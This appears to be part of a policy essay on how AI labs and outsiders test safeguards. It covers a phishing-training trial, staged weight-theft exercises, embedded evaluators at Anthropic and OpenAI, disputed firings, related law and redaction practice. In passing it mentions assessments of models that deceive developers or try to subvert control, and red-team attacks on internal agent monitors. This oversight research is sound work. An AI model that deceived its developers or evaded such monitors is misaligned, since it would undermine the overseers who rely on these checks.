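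On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Suppose 10% of untrained staff and 8.3% of trained staff click on a given email. If each person decides independently, an attacker who emails 20 people and needs only one click would succeed 88% of the time against untrained staff and 82% of the time against trained staff.

The annual security course did no better, since staff who had taken it recently were about as likely to fail as those who had taken it long ago. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson that appeared after a click. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but they chose to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

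The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Without a control group, a manager who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could have wrongly concluded that the training had cut clicks by more than 90%.

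The trial covered one hospital system and the forms of training that companies commonly use, so a better course might do more. It evaluated training, so it doesn't show that attack exercises are useless. But it is the strongest study discussed here, and it found almost no benefit from a safeguard that had seemed obviously sensible. AI labs have similar safeguards, such as security courses for contractors and warnings that appear when an employee moves a sensitive file. A lab could test each of these by giving it to a random half of its staff before relying on it.

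### What carries over to AI labs

A lab can measure how much its own results depend on advance warning by running the same staged theft twice, once in an announced week and once in an unannounced one, with different analysts on duty. If analysts catch the first theft in an hour and the second in four days, the risk estimate should use four days.

Labs should also expect findings to recur. CBEST's list of weaknesses hardly changed in a year, and a lab's might not either. It helps to record each finding's cause, such as "nobody removes old accounts", and count how many causes recur within 12 months. A team that closes 50 findings and sees 30 of the same causes again has mostly fixed individual problems without removing their causes.

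The scope of a test is harder to widen. CISA says ordinary assessments rarely test paths between organisations because of network ownership, legal agreements and suppliers' secrecy. Its testers found such a path from the federal agency into two partners. AI labs depend on cloud companies, data-labelling firms and outside evaluators, so attackers may prefer the routes that are hardest to get permission to test.

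The banks' timetable would be too slow for an AI lab. Test attacks run for twelve weeks every three years, or about 8% of the time, and a lab may release several models during one 18-month testing project. An industry speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that attacks which used to take weeks to prepare now take days. In July, the ECB (2026) told significant banks to take immediate measures against the increased risks from AI-enabled attacks, without waiting for their next test. A fixed library of simulated attacks will lag behind real attackers, so a lab could run the intelligence stage of the banks' tests permanently and attack its own safeguards with whatever techniques it learned about that month.

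The ECB's stress test measured banks' ability to recover, which is a poor measure for AI labs. A bank can restore its systems from backups and sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, but a lab can't get stolen weights back.

Labs can repeat many of their tests as experiments more easily than banks and nuclear plants can. A lab with 40 teams could choose 20 at random for an unannounced exercise and, six months later, stage the same new attack against all 40. Suppose 14 of the teams that had the exercise noticed the attack, compared with 8 of the others. That would be encouraging, but a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time even if the exercise had no effect. The lab would need to repeat the experiment, or pool its results with another lab's, before concluding that the exercises work.

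## Having outsiders check the tests

A lab can act on its own test results, but customers, regulators and other labs have less reason to believe them, because the lab decides what to test, who tests it and what to publish. A result can mislead outsiders even if everyone involved is honest. For example, Anthropic's February risk rating was too low because its assessors had overlooked a set of platforms.

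Selective publication alone can make a good result almost uninformative. Suppose a strong safeguard passes 90% of tests and a weak one passes 30%, and readers initially think a lab's safeguard is equally likely to be either. If the lab commits to publishing one test whatever the result, a pass raises the probability that the safeguard is strong to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If the lab instead runs four independent tests and publishes only one that it passed, a weak safeguard has a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance of passing at least one, and a strong safeguard almost certainly will. The published pass then raises the probability to only about 1 / (1 + 0.76) = 57%. An outsider would make the result more informative just by reporting how many tests the lab had run.

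### Who can do the checking

| Checker | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Reports to the board, but the company pays the auditors | None |
| Hired testers | Whatever the contract allows | They may want another contract | Usually needs the lab's consent |
| Government institutes | Early models, sometimes with safeguards switched off | No financial stake, but they depend on the lab's cooperation | Some, though the lab often reports the results itself |
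| Embedded assessors | Some or most of what employees can see | Varies; some take no payment | Yes, after the lab has requested redactions |
| Uninvited researchers | The same as any customer | High | Yes, but they risk a ban or a lawsuit |

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues for internal auditors who would check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board instead of to the managers responsible for it. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. An auditor with access to every system is well placed to find a platform that nobody had listed, but the public would still have to trust the board's account of the result.

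Hired testers and government institutes have mostly examined models shortly before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes and three private organisations as testers of its o3 model. It said it reports on their findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings to report.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss a lot, because many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs a model. An outside tester with an ordinary account could have attacked Anthropic's classifiers for all eleven months without learning that they were off for 50,000 contractors.

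Uninvited researchers can examine areas the lab hasn't asked anyone to check, but they see little of its internal workings, and the lab may dispute their methods afterwards, as Anthropic did with Cathedral.

### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors work inside a company for weeks or months. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

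METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

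METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, came out three weeks after the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's time, which is not much for a company of Anthropic's size. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

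The redactions were much broader than the October terms suggest. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR began the work in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower terms, so earlier terms may have applied. Reports on work that starts after October will show whether Anthropic limits its redactions to the narrower categories.

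METR did publicly disagree with Anthropic, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

An earlier review had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto is still a problem because readers can't tell whether the company blocked other reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could also have sought an outside review of the August report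 but had not.

Anthropic has a paid evaluator too, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing model safeguards as part of the work and says that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a second reason not to embarrass an AI company.

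### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models try to subvert the company's control, and whether anyone would notice.
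- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction matters a lot because a company's most capable models, and the ones most worth stealing, may be internal. But Transluce takes no payment, will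 report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

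Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. (He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.)

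These terms fall short of what many researchers consider the minimum. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged staff, private conversations with relevant employees, and redactions limited in time and purpose. It also asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and not to tie their pay to their findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

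### The dangers nobody outside is checking

Most of this new work is about models that misbehave. It says much less about people who steal or misuse them.

| Arrangement | Theft of weights | Misuse through jailbreaks | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not in its published assessments | Not in its published assessments | AI agents, not people |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | No | AI models, not people |
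| Accenture at Anthropic | Not announced | Yes | Not announced |
| UK AISI | No | Yes | No |
| Hired penetration testers | Yes, but the results are private | Not usually | Possibly, but the results are private |

Jailbreaks therefore get the most outside attention, as they did before anyone embedded assessors. No arrangement in the table lets outsiders both test defences against human thieves and publish what they find. In the closest one, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

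An assessor wouldn't need to be an expert at breaking into systems to fill this gap. The lab's usual penetration testers could carry out a theft exercise while the assessor chose the date, confirmed that the dummy weight file had the same protection as the real weights, and reported the outcome. That would remove much of the lab's control over the result without giving another group a way to reach the weights.

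The assessor also needs a specific claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the result. Apollo designed this approach for models that covertly work against their developers, but it would work equally well for a claim such as "a contractor with ordinary access can't reach an unreleased model."

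### The firings at OpenAI

An assessor who has to rely on employees for leads will learn little if those employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the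 dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as evidence against self-policing in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). OpenAI has not published its investigation, so the public record doesn't support a firm conclusion about the firings themselves. A company can have good reasons to restrict what staff send to outsiders, even those it has invited.

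The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Someone at OpenAI who notices a gap in a safeguard now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator. Clear written rules on what staff may tell assessors would help, as would a channel that managers can't read. Assessors could also publish how many employees approached them uninvited. If nobody at a company of thousands ever does, the assessors should probably say that they may be missing something.

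### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches securing unreleased weights and using third parties to assess whether its safeguards are effective. The act doesn't set a minimum level of effectiveness or require a company to hire an outside tester.

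The words "comply with" give the act some force. If a developer promises in its framework to hold an outside theft exercise every six months, skipping one could break the law. But a developer with a vague framework has less to comply with, so the act may discourage developers from making the specific claims that testers need.

The act also protects employees who work on serious risks when they report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside assessors, although other laws might protect some conversations with them.

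European law requires more. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They must also name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and check that it stops them.

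The code therefore requires evidence that safeguards work against all three dangers. It also calls for outside evaluations of models, with exceptions. But the detailed evidence goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code's success will depend on how well the office's officials can judge red-team reports.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Its incident reporting rules are stricter, but its safeguard rules also mainly require a company to publish a framework and follow it.

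### How much to publish

Publishing how testers got past a safeguard can help the next attacker do the same, but if a report leaves this out, readers have to trust whoever wrote it. This conflict is much weaker for the outcome of an attack, such as how long the testers had and whether they succeeded.

Companies also redact for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but readers should know which reason applies, because a lab can usually describe a weakness safely once it has repaired it everywhere, while a research secret can stay valuable for years.

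Assessors and companies have tried several compromises:

- A reviewer sees everything and grades the redactions. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, judging among other things how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were good.
- The public report states whether redactions affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.
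- The board gets the full version, as in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI.
- The company gets time to repair a weakness before anyone publishes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that this is one of OpenAI's principles for outside assessments.

The statement about redactions is probably the most useful of these for ordinary readers, because it reveals no company secrets. After METR's November assessment, readers at least knew they were relying on METR's judgement for much of the argument. A full report to the board helps only if the board is willing to overrule managers.

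It is reasonable to give the lab time for repairs, but there should be a deadline that it can't extend by itself. Otherwise, the hardest weaknesses to fix would stay secret longest, and customers would keep relying on a safeguard that the lab knows is broken. An assessor could publish a test's outcome immediately and withhold the method until the repair passes a retest or the deadline arrives. If the deadline comes first, the assessor could report that the weakness is still open without explaining how to exploit it.
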